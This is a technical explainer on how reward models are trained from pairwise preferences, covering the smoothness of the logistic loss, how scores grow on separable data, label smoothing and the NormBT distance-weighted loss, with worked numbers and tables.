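# Smoothness of pairwise preference training and the reliability of reward models as graders

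## How does a model learn to score answers from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of language models train reward models on comparisons because they have no formula for most of what they want from an answer, such as helpfulness, clarity, honesty and the right tone. People or other language models choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit the network to many of these choices. This is one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of methods that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They then use the reward model as a grader, relying on its scores to select, filter or reinforce answers that nobody has compared.

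Fitting the model minimises a function called the pairwise logistic loss. Small changes in the function's input cause only small changes in its value and slope, and both can be bounded with explicit constants. This smoothness does not by itself ensure that the grader gives similar answers similar scores, or that small errors in training stay small in use. To see why, we need to know exactly what the loss takes as its input.

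### Why people choose between two answers

Choosing between two answers is easier for annotators than writing the ideal answer or grading every answer on a scale. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that an open-ended question may have many acceptable answers, and that a rater can often tell which of two is safer or more helpful without being able to write the best one. A rater may also choose confidently between two answers without knowing whether one of them deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

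Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, uses answers about Paris to show why comparisons are easier to interpret than ratings. If an annotator gives one sentence about the city a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, the rating means little unless one knows how that annotator uses the scale. An annotator choosing between the bare word "Paris" and a longer answer that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower picks the longer one, and there is no scale to interpret. Some pairs need no annotator. In mathematics, a correct solution beats an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", a developer can sample one answer with the instruction and one without it, then check which complies with a few lines of code.

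The drawback is that a choice carries very little information. Some interfaces let raters record how much better the winner is (Anthropic's early data for its Claude models used an eight-point scale), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one shorter but missing a critical caveat. The label records that the cautious answer won, but not how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. The reward model has to infer that from other pairs and represent all of it with a single score for each answer, which is impossible for some sets of preferences.

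### From choices to scores

The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It applies equally to chess players, wines and chatbots. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

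Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number. So one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and calls $r_i$ the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half. The two scores enter only through their difference, and that difference is the logarithm of the odds that $i$ wins.

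*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the sigmoid from assumptions about imperfect annotators. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator misjudges both answers by some personal bias and then picks the one that seems to score higher. If the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first answer with probability exactly $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Normally distributed biases would give the older Thurstone model, which has a slightly different S-curve. The sigmoid is therefore an assumption about how annotators err, and people prefer it partly because it fits well and partly because it is easy to work with. The assumption also fixes the unit of measurement, so a score gap of 1 is large or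 small only relative to how much annotators disagree.

Answers are harder to score this way than chatbots because each one appears in far fewer comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, an answer typically takes part in one comparison, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons, while the theoretical minimum for estimating $N$ separate scores grows like $N \log N$. The grader will also have to score new answers that are not among the $N$.

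The solution is to estimate a function that computes scores from an answer's features, rather than a separate number for each answer. Sports statisticians did this decades ago when they predicted a new team's strength from its features. For text, a language model supplies the features. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design. The language model processes the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ together, and a small linear layer turns the network's internal vector at the last token into the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters. Each comparison adjusts parameters that all answers share, so the model can score an answer that no annotator ever saw, although that score is an extrapolation.

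### The pairwise logistic loss

Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and call

$$d = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

the score gap. The model gives the recorded choice probability $\sigma(d)$. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d}).$$

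If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −1 and the loss 1.31. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ whichever one the annotator chooses. Widening the gap in favor of the preferred answer always lowers the loss, but no finite gap brings it to zero.

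Training averages this quantity over all pairs in the dataset and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for preference pairs, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents it as the standard starting point before proposing a change. Meta modified the loss for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the gap when annotators had expressed a strong preference, so the model had to score those answers further apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

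### The missing zero point

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt. The new gap is

$$[r_\theta(x, y_w) + c(x)] - [r_\theta(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) = d.$$

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels. In the worked example, scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would again give a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal it, however many are collected. A score of 1.5 on a question about tax law and a score of 0.5 on a request for a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. Zhao concludes that a reward model should be judged by how well it predicts held-out choices and by downstream results, and that its raw score should not be read as an absolute measure of quality.

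The network still learns some offset for each prompt, but this depends on the network's starting weights and architecture because the labels do not constrain it. Developers who want scores in a predictable range have to add something to the training method. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for language models that call software tools, adds a term to the training objective to keep the scores centred on zero. Developers could also compare answers to different prompts, because the prompts' separate offsets do not cancel in such pairs. With enough of these pairs, only one offset, common to all prompts, would remain free. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason against using them, but most datasets do not contain them.

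### What graders are for

How much the missing zero point matters depends on the use.

The simplest use of a grader is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes $N$ answers to one prompt, the grader scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The constant $c(x)$ shifts all $N$ scores equally, so it cannot change the winner. Sun and colleagues stress that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the winner unchanged, so for this purpose a grader can be badly wrong about the gaps between scores as long as it ranks the answers correctly.

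Filtering is more sensitive to a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. A developer who wants clean training data might keep every answer, to any prompt, that scores above 1. If two answers to a prompt score 1.5 and 0.5, the filter keeps one. It would keep both if 1 were added to each score and neither if 1 were subtracted, although the training loss is the same in all three cases. Keeping the best answers to each prompt avoids the problem.

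The most demanding use is as the reward in reinforcement learning. There a second model, the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The per-prompt constant turns out to be harmless here too, at least on average. The policy's update weights each answer's direction of change, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, by its score, and since the probabilities of all answers sum to one,

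$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0.$$

A constant added to every score doesn't change the expected update, because it multiplies a term that averages to zero. However, a large constant makes individual updates noisier unless the algorithm subtracts it.

The sizes of the gaps between scores do matter for training a policy. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Zhao proves the standard result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. A grader that ranks every pair correctly but triples the gaps would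 work just as well for best-of-N, but it would change the policy much more.

### Lipschitz and smooth

Both words describe limits on how fast something changes. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\,|a - b| \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For a differentiable function of one variable, this means that the slope stays between $-L$ and $L$. In optimisation theory, a function is smooth if its slope has a finite Lipschitz constant. Its second derivative, where it exists, then stays within fixed limits, which restricts how sharply the graph can bend.

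Neither Lipschitz continuity nor smoothness implies the other. The function $f(t) = |t|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but it is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function $f(t) = t^2$ is smooth because its slope, $2t$, changes at a constant rate of 2, but it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope grows without limit. The function $f(t) = \sqrt{1 + t^2}$, which looks like $|t|$ with the corner rounded off, has both properties. Its slope stays between −1 and 1, and its second derivative never exceeds 1.

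The definitions are the same for functions of many variables, except that the length of a vector replaces the absolute value and the gradient replaces the slope. They set only upper limits, so a function that returns 0 for every input has Lipschitz constant 0 and is perfectly smooth.

### Three functions that might be smooth

"The loss is smooth" is an incomplete statement until one says what varies. In reward modelling there are three candidates:

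- **The loss as a function of the score gap**, $\ell(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d})$. One number goes in and one comes out. This function is both Lipschitz and smooth, and its constants are the same for every network and every dataset.
- **The loss as a function of the parameters**, $\theta \mapsto \ell\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$. The input may be billions of numbers, and the network sits between them and the gap. Training moves along this function.
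- **The score as a function of the answer**, $y \mapsto r_\theta(x, y)$, with the parameters fixed. This is the grader itself. Its input is text, so the definition needs a distance between answers before it means anything, and different distances give different constants.

A toy model shows that good behaviour in the gap does not extend to the other two. In this model, an answer is a single number $y$, and the network is a chain of three layers that each multiply by the same weight $\theta$, so $r_\theta(y) = \theta^3 y$. For a single training comparison in which $y = 1$ beat $y = 0$, the gap is $d = \theta^3$.

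At $\theta = -10$, the gap is −1000, the loss is about 1000, and its slope in $\theta$ is about −300. At $\theta = -100$, the slope is about −30,000. The second derivative also keeps growing, from about 60 to about 600, so the loss is neither Lipschitz nor smooth as a function of $\theta$. The growth comes entirely from the layers multiplying one another, since $\ell$ itself is unchanged.

For a fixed $\theta$, the score changes by $\theta^3$ for each unit of $y$. At $\theta = 1$ this slope is 1, and the loss on the training pair is 0.31. At $\theta = 2$ the score is eight times as steep, and the loss has fallen to about 0.0003. On this pair, lowering the loss means making the score steeper, so minimizing a perfectly smooth $\ell$ drives up the score's Lipschitz constant. The implication fails in the other direction too. At $\theta = 0$ the score is flat in $y$, with Lipschitz constant 0,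 but the loss as a function of $\theta$ is still as unbounded as before.

Limiting the network's parameter $\theta$ gives bounds on all three functions. If the developer keeps $\theta$ between −2 and 2, the gap changes by at most 12 per unit of $\theta$, so 12 times the Lipschitz constant of $\ell$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the loss in $\theta$. The score also changes by at most 8 per unit of $y$. Both the 12 and the 8 come from the limit on $\theta$ and would be the same with a different loss function.

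## How smooth is the pairwise loss?

The pairwise logistic loss is $\ell(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the score gap. Differentiating it shows that the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and its slope has Lipschitz constant 1/4.

### Slope and curvature

The first derivative is

$$\ell'(d) = \frac{-e^{-d}}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d) - 1.$$

Since $\sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, the size of the slope, $1 - \sigma(d)$, is the predicted probability of the opposite choice, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the model confidently ranks a pair wrong and close to 0 when it confidently ranks the pair right.

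Differentiating again gives the curvature:

$$\ell''(d) = \sigma(d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The curvature peaks at a gap of zero, because two numbers that sum to one have their largest product when both are one half. It is the same at −4 as at 4, so it doesn't depend on which answer won. It also changes slowly. *Randomized Block Cubic Newton Method* (2018), a paper on optimisation algorithms, proves that the third derivative never exceeds $1/(6\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.096, in absolute value.

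| Score gap | Loss | Size of slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The entries in the last row agree because all three quantities approach $e^{-d}$ as the gap grows.

### What one pair can do

Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 6 points above a bad one, but an annotator mistakenly prefers the bad one. The gap, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, is then −6, and the loss is about 6. The slope's magnitude is 0.998, hardly more than at a gap of −4, and it stays below 1 however strongly the scores contradict the label.

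That is still a strong pull compared with the pull of correct labels. At a gap of 6, a correct label has a pull of 0.0025, so it takes about 400 correct labels to balance one wrong one. At a gap of 2 it takes about seven, and at a gap of $d$ it takes $e^d$. Rare labelling errors therefore shrink large gaps much more than medium ones. If annotators flip 1% of labels at random, and the model has enough comparisons of each pair to fit the resulting frequencies, a gap that should be 2 settles at 1.93 and one that should be 6 settles at about 4.4.

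Correct labels provide very little information about the exact size of a large gap. Widening a gap from 6 to 7 lowers the loss by less than 0.002, because the predicted probability of the recorded choice rises only from 99.75% to 99.91%. The curvature of the loss measures how much information one comparison provides about the gap. Estimating one pair's gap to within a standard error of 0.5 takes roughly 16 repeated comparisons if the true gap is zero and roughly 1,600 if it is 6.

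One way around this is to assume that gaps are never large. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023), in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, require that no item in a comparison be more than $k$ times as strong as its opponent. Gaps then stay within $\log k$ of zero, and the curvature is at least $k/(1+k)^2$. Gradient methods converge quickly when the curvature is bounded below as well as above. The assumption is harder to justify for reward models, because their training data often include pairs with an obvious winner. Without it, a model can predict choices well while the sizes of its gaps remain poorly determined.

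### Both scores at once

With respect to the pair $(r_w, r_l)$, the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, the gradient of the loss is $(\ell'(d), -\ell'(d))$. A training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts. The length of this gradient is $\sqrt{2}\,|\ell'(d)|$, which is always less than $\sqrt{2}$. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\ell''(d) \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

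The Hessian of the loss with respect to the two scores has eigenvalues $2\ell''(d)$ and 0, so the curvature is at most 1/2. It reaches this maximum when the scores start out equal and move apart. The curvature is zero when both scores rise by the same amount, because the loss depends only on their difference and doesn't fix a zero point.

These constants assume that changes in the scores are measured by Euclidean length. Tewari and Chaudhuri (2014), in *On Lipschitz Continuity and Smoothness of Loss Functions in Learning to Rank*, study search engines, where the loss depends on the scores of a whole list of documents, and they argue for measuring a change by the largest movement of any one score. By that measure, the Lipschitz constant of the pairwise loss is 2, because two scores that each move by 1 in opposite directions change the gap by 2. For a list of $m$ documents, this measure can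 improve error bounds by a factor of up to $\sqrt{m}$. It doesn't improve the bound for pairs, because the older bound multiplies the Euclidean constant $\sqrt{2}$ by $\sqrt{m}$, which also gives 2 when $m = 2$.

### A linear scorer on fixed features

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, so the constants that matter are those with respect to $\theta$. They are simple if the scorer is linear. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse a reward model in which only the last layer is trained, so the score is $r_\theta(x, y) = \theta^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi(x, y)$ is a fixed vector of features. They freeze the features to keep the theory tractable, and acknowledge that real systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT train the features too.

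Write $z = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$ for the difference between the two feature vectors of a pair. The gap is $d = \theta^\top z$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \ell'(d)\, z, \qquad \nabla^2_\theta\, \ell = \ell''(d)\, z z^\top.$$

For each pair, the gradient is shorter than $z$, and the curvature is at most $\|z\|^2/4$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if $R$ is the length of the largest feature difference in the dataset, the training loss has Lipschitz constant $R$ and smoothness constant $R^2/4$. With $R = 10$, these are 10 and 25. Doubling all the features would double the Lipschitz constant and quadruple the smoothness constant.

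A developer can use the smoothness constant to choose a safe step size for training. Gradient descent with a fixed step size below 2 divided by the smoothness constant lowers the loss at every step until the gradient vanishes. Here that limit is $8/R^2$, or 0.08 when $R = 10$.

A floor on the curvature requires a limit on the parameters as well. Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than some $M$ and that $\theta$ is no longer than some $B$. Two feature vectors can then differ by at most $2M$, every gap lies between $-2MB$ and $2MB$, and

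$$\ell''(d) \ge \frac{1}{2 + e^{2MB} + e^{-2MB}}.$$

For $MB = 1$ the floor is 0.105, and for $MB = 3$ it is 0.0025, the same values as at gaps of 2 and 6 in the table. The floor falls exponentially as the limit on the parameters loosens, while the ceiling stays at 1/4. The floor applies only to directions in feature space along which the two answers of some pair differ. In every other direction, the training loss is completely flat.

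In a deep network, the gradient of the gap with respect to all the parameters replaces $z$, and this gradient has no fixed maximum length.

### Hinge, squared and probit losses

Other losses on the gap penalise mistakes differently. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - d)$, falls linearly until the gap reaches 1 and is zero after that. The squared loss, $(1 - d)^2$, penalises any departure from a gap of exactly 1. The probit loss, $-\log \Phi(d)$, replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and corresponds to the Thurstone model.

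| Loss | Slope at −4 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 6 | Limit on slope | Limit on curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.98 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.0025 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none: the slope jumps at 1 |
| Squared | −10 | −2 | 2 | 10 | none | 2 |
| Probit | −4.2 | −0.80 | −0.055 | −0.000000006 | none | 1 |

A gap of 1 means different things in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, so how the values change along each row is more comparable than the individual values. Only the logistic loss is both Lipschitz and smooth. Under the probit loss, the gradient from a badly misranked pair grows roughly in proportion to the gap, because the normal distribution makes extreme annotator errors so improbable that a single one counts as strong evidence against the current scores. The squared loss has the same weakness with mislabelled pairs, and it also reduces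 the gap on pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The hinge loss limits the pull of a bad label just as well as the logistic loss does, but it discards information about how often an answer wins. When annotators compare a pair many times and the model can choose the gap freely, the logistic loss leads to a gap of 0.04 if one answer wins 51% of the time and 4.6 if it wins 99% of the time. The hinge loss leads to a gap of 1 in both cases. The squared loss distinguishes the two cases, with gaps of 0.02 and 0.98, but it can never produce a gap above 1.

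Bad data can still harm training when the loss has bounded slopes. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove guarantees for both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models when the true scores are bounded. This bound matters more for the Thurstone model, because its largest possible slope grows with the range of score gaps, whereas the logistic slope stays below 1 over any range. In their simulations, the true gaps ranged up to 4 in size, and they made the labels nearly random for between 10% and 80% of the pairs. As this share rose, the learned scores led to worse choices under both models.

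### Why the scores keep growing

Because the logistic loss never reaches zero, training never reaches a minimum on some datasets. A set of comparisons is linearly separable if some parameter vector $\theta$ gives every recorded winner a higher score than its loser, so that $\theta^\top z > 0$ for every pair. Doubling $\theta$ doubles every gap in score and lowers every loss. Repeated doubling brings the average loss closer to zero, but no finite $\theta$ makes it exactly zero.

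Preference data can be separable even if the labels are random. Suppose the feature vectors have 4,096 entries and the dataset contains 4,000 pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Then some $\theta$ gives every pair a gap of exactly 1, however the pairs are labeled. A million noisy pairs would almost certainly not be separable with the same features, though a developer who trains the whole network has far more freedom to fit them. Opposite labels for the same pair would make the data inseparable, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

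The simplest example has one pair, one parameter and $z = 1$, so the gap is $\theta$ itself. If training starts at zero and moves continuously down the slope, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1 - \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^\theta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta + e^\theta = t + 1.$$

The gap is 4.6 at time 100, 9.2 at time 10,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000. At time $t$ the slope is about $1/t$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit even though its terms shrink to zero. The bound on the gradient limits how fast a score can move, but not how far it eventually goes.

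With many pairs, the length of $\theta$ still grows like $\log t$, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that maximises the smallest gap in the dataset for a given length of $\theta$. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves this for linear models. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains why this helps. Many directions fit the training data perfectly, and according to standard theory, those with large margins should do better on new data.

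Convergence to this direction is very slow, however. The remaining error shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, attribute the slowness to vanishing gradients. They show that, for linear models with a purely exponential loss, increasingly aggressive steps improve the rate to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. The growth also continues with large steps, since *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to constant step sizes beyond the safe limit, where the loss can rise on some steps. The limiting direction depends on the optimiser, and adaptive methods such as Adam, which is commonly used for language models, can lead to a different one.

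Zhao's distinction between scale and direction also matters for graders. With a linear scorer, the order of the answers depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so a longer vector doesn't change which answer wins in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Training the grader for longer on separable data can therefore weaken the penalty unintentionally.

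### Score penalties and label smoothing

Developers can stop the growth by penalising large scores. Suppose they add $\lambda(r_w^2 + r_l^2)$ to the loss of each pair. If the model can set both scores freely, the best choice is $d/2$ and $-d/2$, with $d$ satisfying

$$1 - \sigma(d) = \lambda d.$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$ the gap stops growing at 3.4, and for $\lambda = 0.001$ it stops at 5.2. The penalty adds $2\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, including the one in which both scores rise together, so it also fixes the zero point of the scores. The loss is no longer globally Lipschitz, because the penalty's slope grows with the scores. On pairs with a single label, the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines the size of the gap. A penalty on the squared sum $(r_w + r_l)^2$ also keeps scores centred on zero, but it would not stop the gap from growing, because scores of 50 and −50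 sum to zero and incur no penalty.

Subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap $d$, as Meta did for Llama 2, changes the loss to $\ell(d - m)$, which shifts the curve to the right. Its Lipschitz and smoothness constants are still 1 and 1/4, and it still decreases as $d$ grows, however large $d$ gets.

Label smoothing does stop it. This technique treats every label as if it had a small probability $\alpha$ of being wrong:

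$$\ell_\alpha(d) = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(d) + \alpha\,\ell(-d) = \ell(d) + \alpha d.$$

The last step uses the identity $\ell(-d) = \ell(d) + d$. Label smoothing therefore adds a small penalty proportional to the gap. This leaves the curvature unchanged, but the slope becomes $\sigma(d) - (1 - \alpha)$, which is zero at $d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. The gap that minimizes the loss is 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

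*When Distance Distracts* (2025), a paper on the training signal of reward models, describes label smoothing as uniformly reducing the strength of the gradient across all pairs. This is accurate only for pairs below the target gap. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the size of the slope at a gap of zero falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At a gap of 6, the slope goes from −0.0025 to about 0.097, so training on the pair now narrows the gap, with a slope about forty times as large as the one that previously widened it.

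The measured benefits of label smoothing are modest. *GRAM* (2025) tested generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning a score. Ordinary label smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% in one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% in another, while the paper's own variant reached 70.6% and 83.6%. Accuracy is only how often the model picks the right answer, so we can't tell from these figures whether smoothing brought the model's confidence closer to the true preference probabilities.

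## What decides how strongly one pair changes the model?

The slope of the pairwise loss never exceeds 1, but it measures only how hard a pair pulls on its own score gap. Training changes the parameters, and some gaps are much more sensitive to the parameters than others. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, d.$$

Here $1 - \sigma(d)$ is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make, and $\nabla_\theta\, d$ measures how the gap changes with the parameters. *When Distance Distracts*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the length of $\nabla_\theta\, d$ depends mainly on how far apart the two answers are in the network's internal representation. If so, the standard loss changes the model most on pairs the network represents differently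 and changes it little on pairs it represents similarly, even when the network ranks those similar pairs wrongly.

### The pull on the score layer

Split the parameters into the linear score layer, with weight vector $v$ and offset $b$, and everything before it, which researchers call the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and an answer into a final vector $h$, and the score is $v^\top h + b$. Write $z = h_w - h_l$ for the difference between the vectors of the preferred and the rejected answer. The offset cancels, so $d = v^\top z$, and the gradient with respect to $v$ has length

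$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\, \|z\|.$$

This is exact, and it is the same result as for a linear scorer on fixed features, except that $z$ now changes as the backbone learns. The length $\|z\|$ is the representation distance.

A pair that the model already ranks correctly can pull harder than one it ranks wrongly if its distance is larger. In a safety pair, one answer might refuse a harmful request while the other complies. If the model ranks this pair correctly with a gap of 2, and the distance is 10, the pull is 0.119 × 10 = 1.19. In a coding pair, the answers might differ by a single error. If the model ranks this pair wrongly with a gap of −1, and the distance is 1, the pull is 0.731 × 1 = 0.73. The safety pair then pulls 1.6 times as hard as the coding pair.

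The two responses in a real coding pair can be nearly identical. In one of the paper's examples, two Go functions turn grade averages into letter grades and differ only in the lowest grade, where one returns "E", as the task asked, and the other returns "E+".

The size of the gap is at most $\|v\|$ times the distance. If $v$ has length 1, a gap of −1 at a distance of 1 is as wrong as the model can be about that pair. The safety pair's gap has a size of only 2 out of a possible 10, so most of the difference between its two vectors (a component of length 9.8) lies in directions that currently have no effect on the score. A gradient step still moves $v$ along the whole of $z$. Some of those directions may reflect good reasons for the preference that the model hasn't learned yet, while others may reflect incidental differences in length or tone.

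### From the score layer to the whole network

The score layer has a few thousand weights and the backbone has billions, so the formula above covers a tiny part of the model. Let $J_w$ and $J_l$ be the Jacobians of the two answers, the matrices of derivatives of $h_w$ and $h_l$ with respect to the backbone's parameters. The gradient with respect to the backbone has length

$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\, \big\|(J_w - J_l)^\top v\big\|,$$

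which does not contain the distance at all. *When Distance Distracts* brings it in by assuming that $\|J_w - J_l\| \le L\,\|z\|$ for some constant $L$. The gradient for the whole network then satisfies

$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\|z\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta\, \ell\| \;\le\; \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\|z\|\sqrt{1 + L^2\|v\|^2}.$$

The lower bound holds without any assumption, because the full gradient is at least as large as its score-layer part. A distant pair therefore changes the model strongly unless the model ranks it correctly with confidence. The claim that close pairs change the model weakly depends on the upper bound, which requires the assumption about the Jacobians.

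The paper describes this assumption as a kind of local smoothness. It limits how much the Jacobian can change by how much the output changes. This is much stronger than smoothness in the usual sense, which uses the change in the input, because a network can map two quite different answers to the same vector through different intermediate computations.

The inequality fails in a small example. Suppose the final vector is a single number, $h = \psi_1 a_1 + \psi_2 a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the answer and $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = 1$. Answers with $(a_1, a_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both get $h = 1$, so their distance is zero. Their Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, so no finite $L$ can satisfy the inequality. With $v = 1$, the upper bound implies a gradient of zero, but the actual gradient has length 0.71, and one step of size 0.1 separates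 the two scores by 0.1. A pair can therefore produce a strong training signal even when the network gives both answers the same final vector.

The assumption is more plausible for answers like the two Go functions, since a network processes nearly identical texts in nearly the same way. But $L$ could be large even there, and the bounds would then allow a pair at distance 1 to change the model more than a pair at distance 10 with the same prediction error. We can't settle this with algebra, so the case for close pairs has to depend on measured gradients.

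Those measurements mostly support the paper. Among pairs with nearly equal score gaps, the gradient norm rose with the distance. The correlation between $\|z\|$ and the length of $\nabla_\theta\, d$ was 0.928 for gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the start of reward-model training and 0.932 somewhat later. At 0.682, distance accounts for less than half of the variation in that length, so it is only a rough guide early in that model's training.

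The paper then analysed RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Its four categories are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradient norm and the smallest average distance, while the average distance was much larger for Safety and Chat pairs. This pattern fits the explanation, but the paper acknowledges that it analysed only the gradients' magnitudes, not their directions. Many small gradients that point the same way can outweigh a few large ones that cancel.

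### Dividing by the distance

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks as the distance grows:

$$\frac{\mu}{\|z\| + \epsilon}\; \ell(d).$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ideal divisor would be the length of $\nabla_\theta\, d$, but computing that for every pair requires extra passes through the network, whereas $\|z\|$ is available as soon as the model has scored the two answers. Training treats the weight as a constant because otherwise the network could lower its loss just by moving the two vectors apart.

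$\mu$ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, the algorithm sets $\mu$ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch's mean distance. The running average is necessary because distances drift a lot as the backbone learns. Without $\mu$, if all distances doubled, every pair's weighted loss would halve, even though the pairs' relative distances stayed the same.

Suppose $\mu$ is 5.5, the mean distance of the safety pair and the coding pair from before.

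| | Safety pair | Coding pair |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2 | −1 |
| Representation distance | 10 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| Pull on the score layer, plain loss | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| NormBT weight | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Pull on the score layer, NormBT | 0.66 | 4.02 |
| Change in own gap per unit of step size, plain loss | 11.9 | 0.73 |
| Change in own gap per unit of step size, NormBT | 6.6 | 4.0 |

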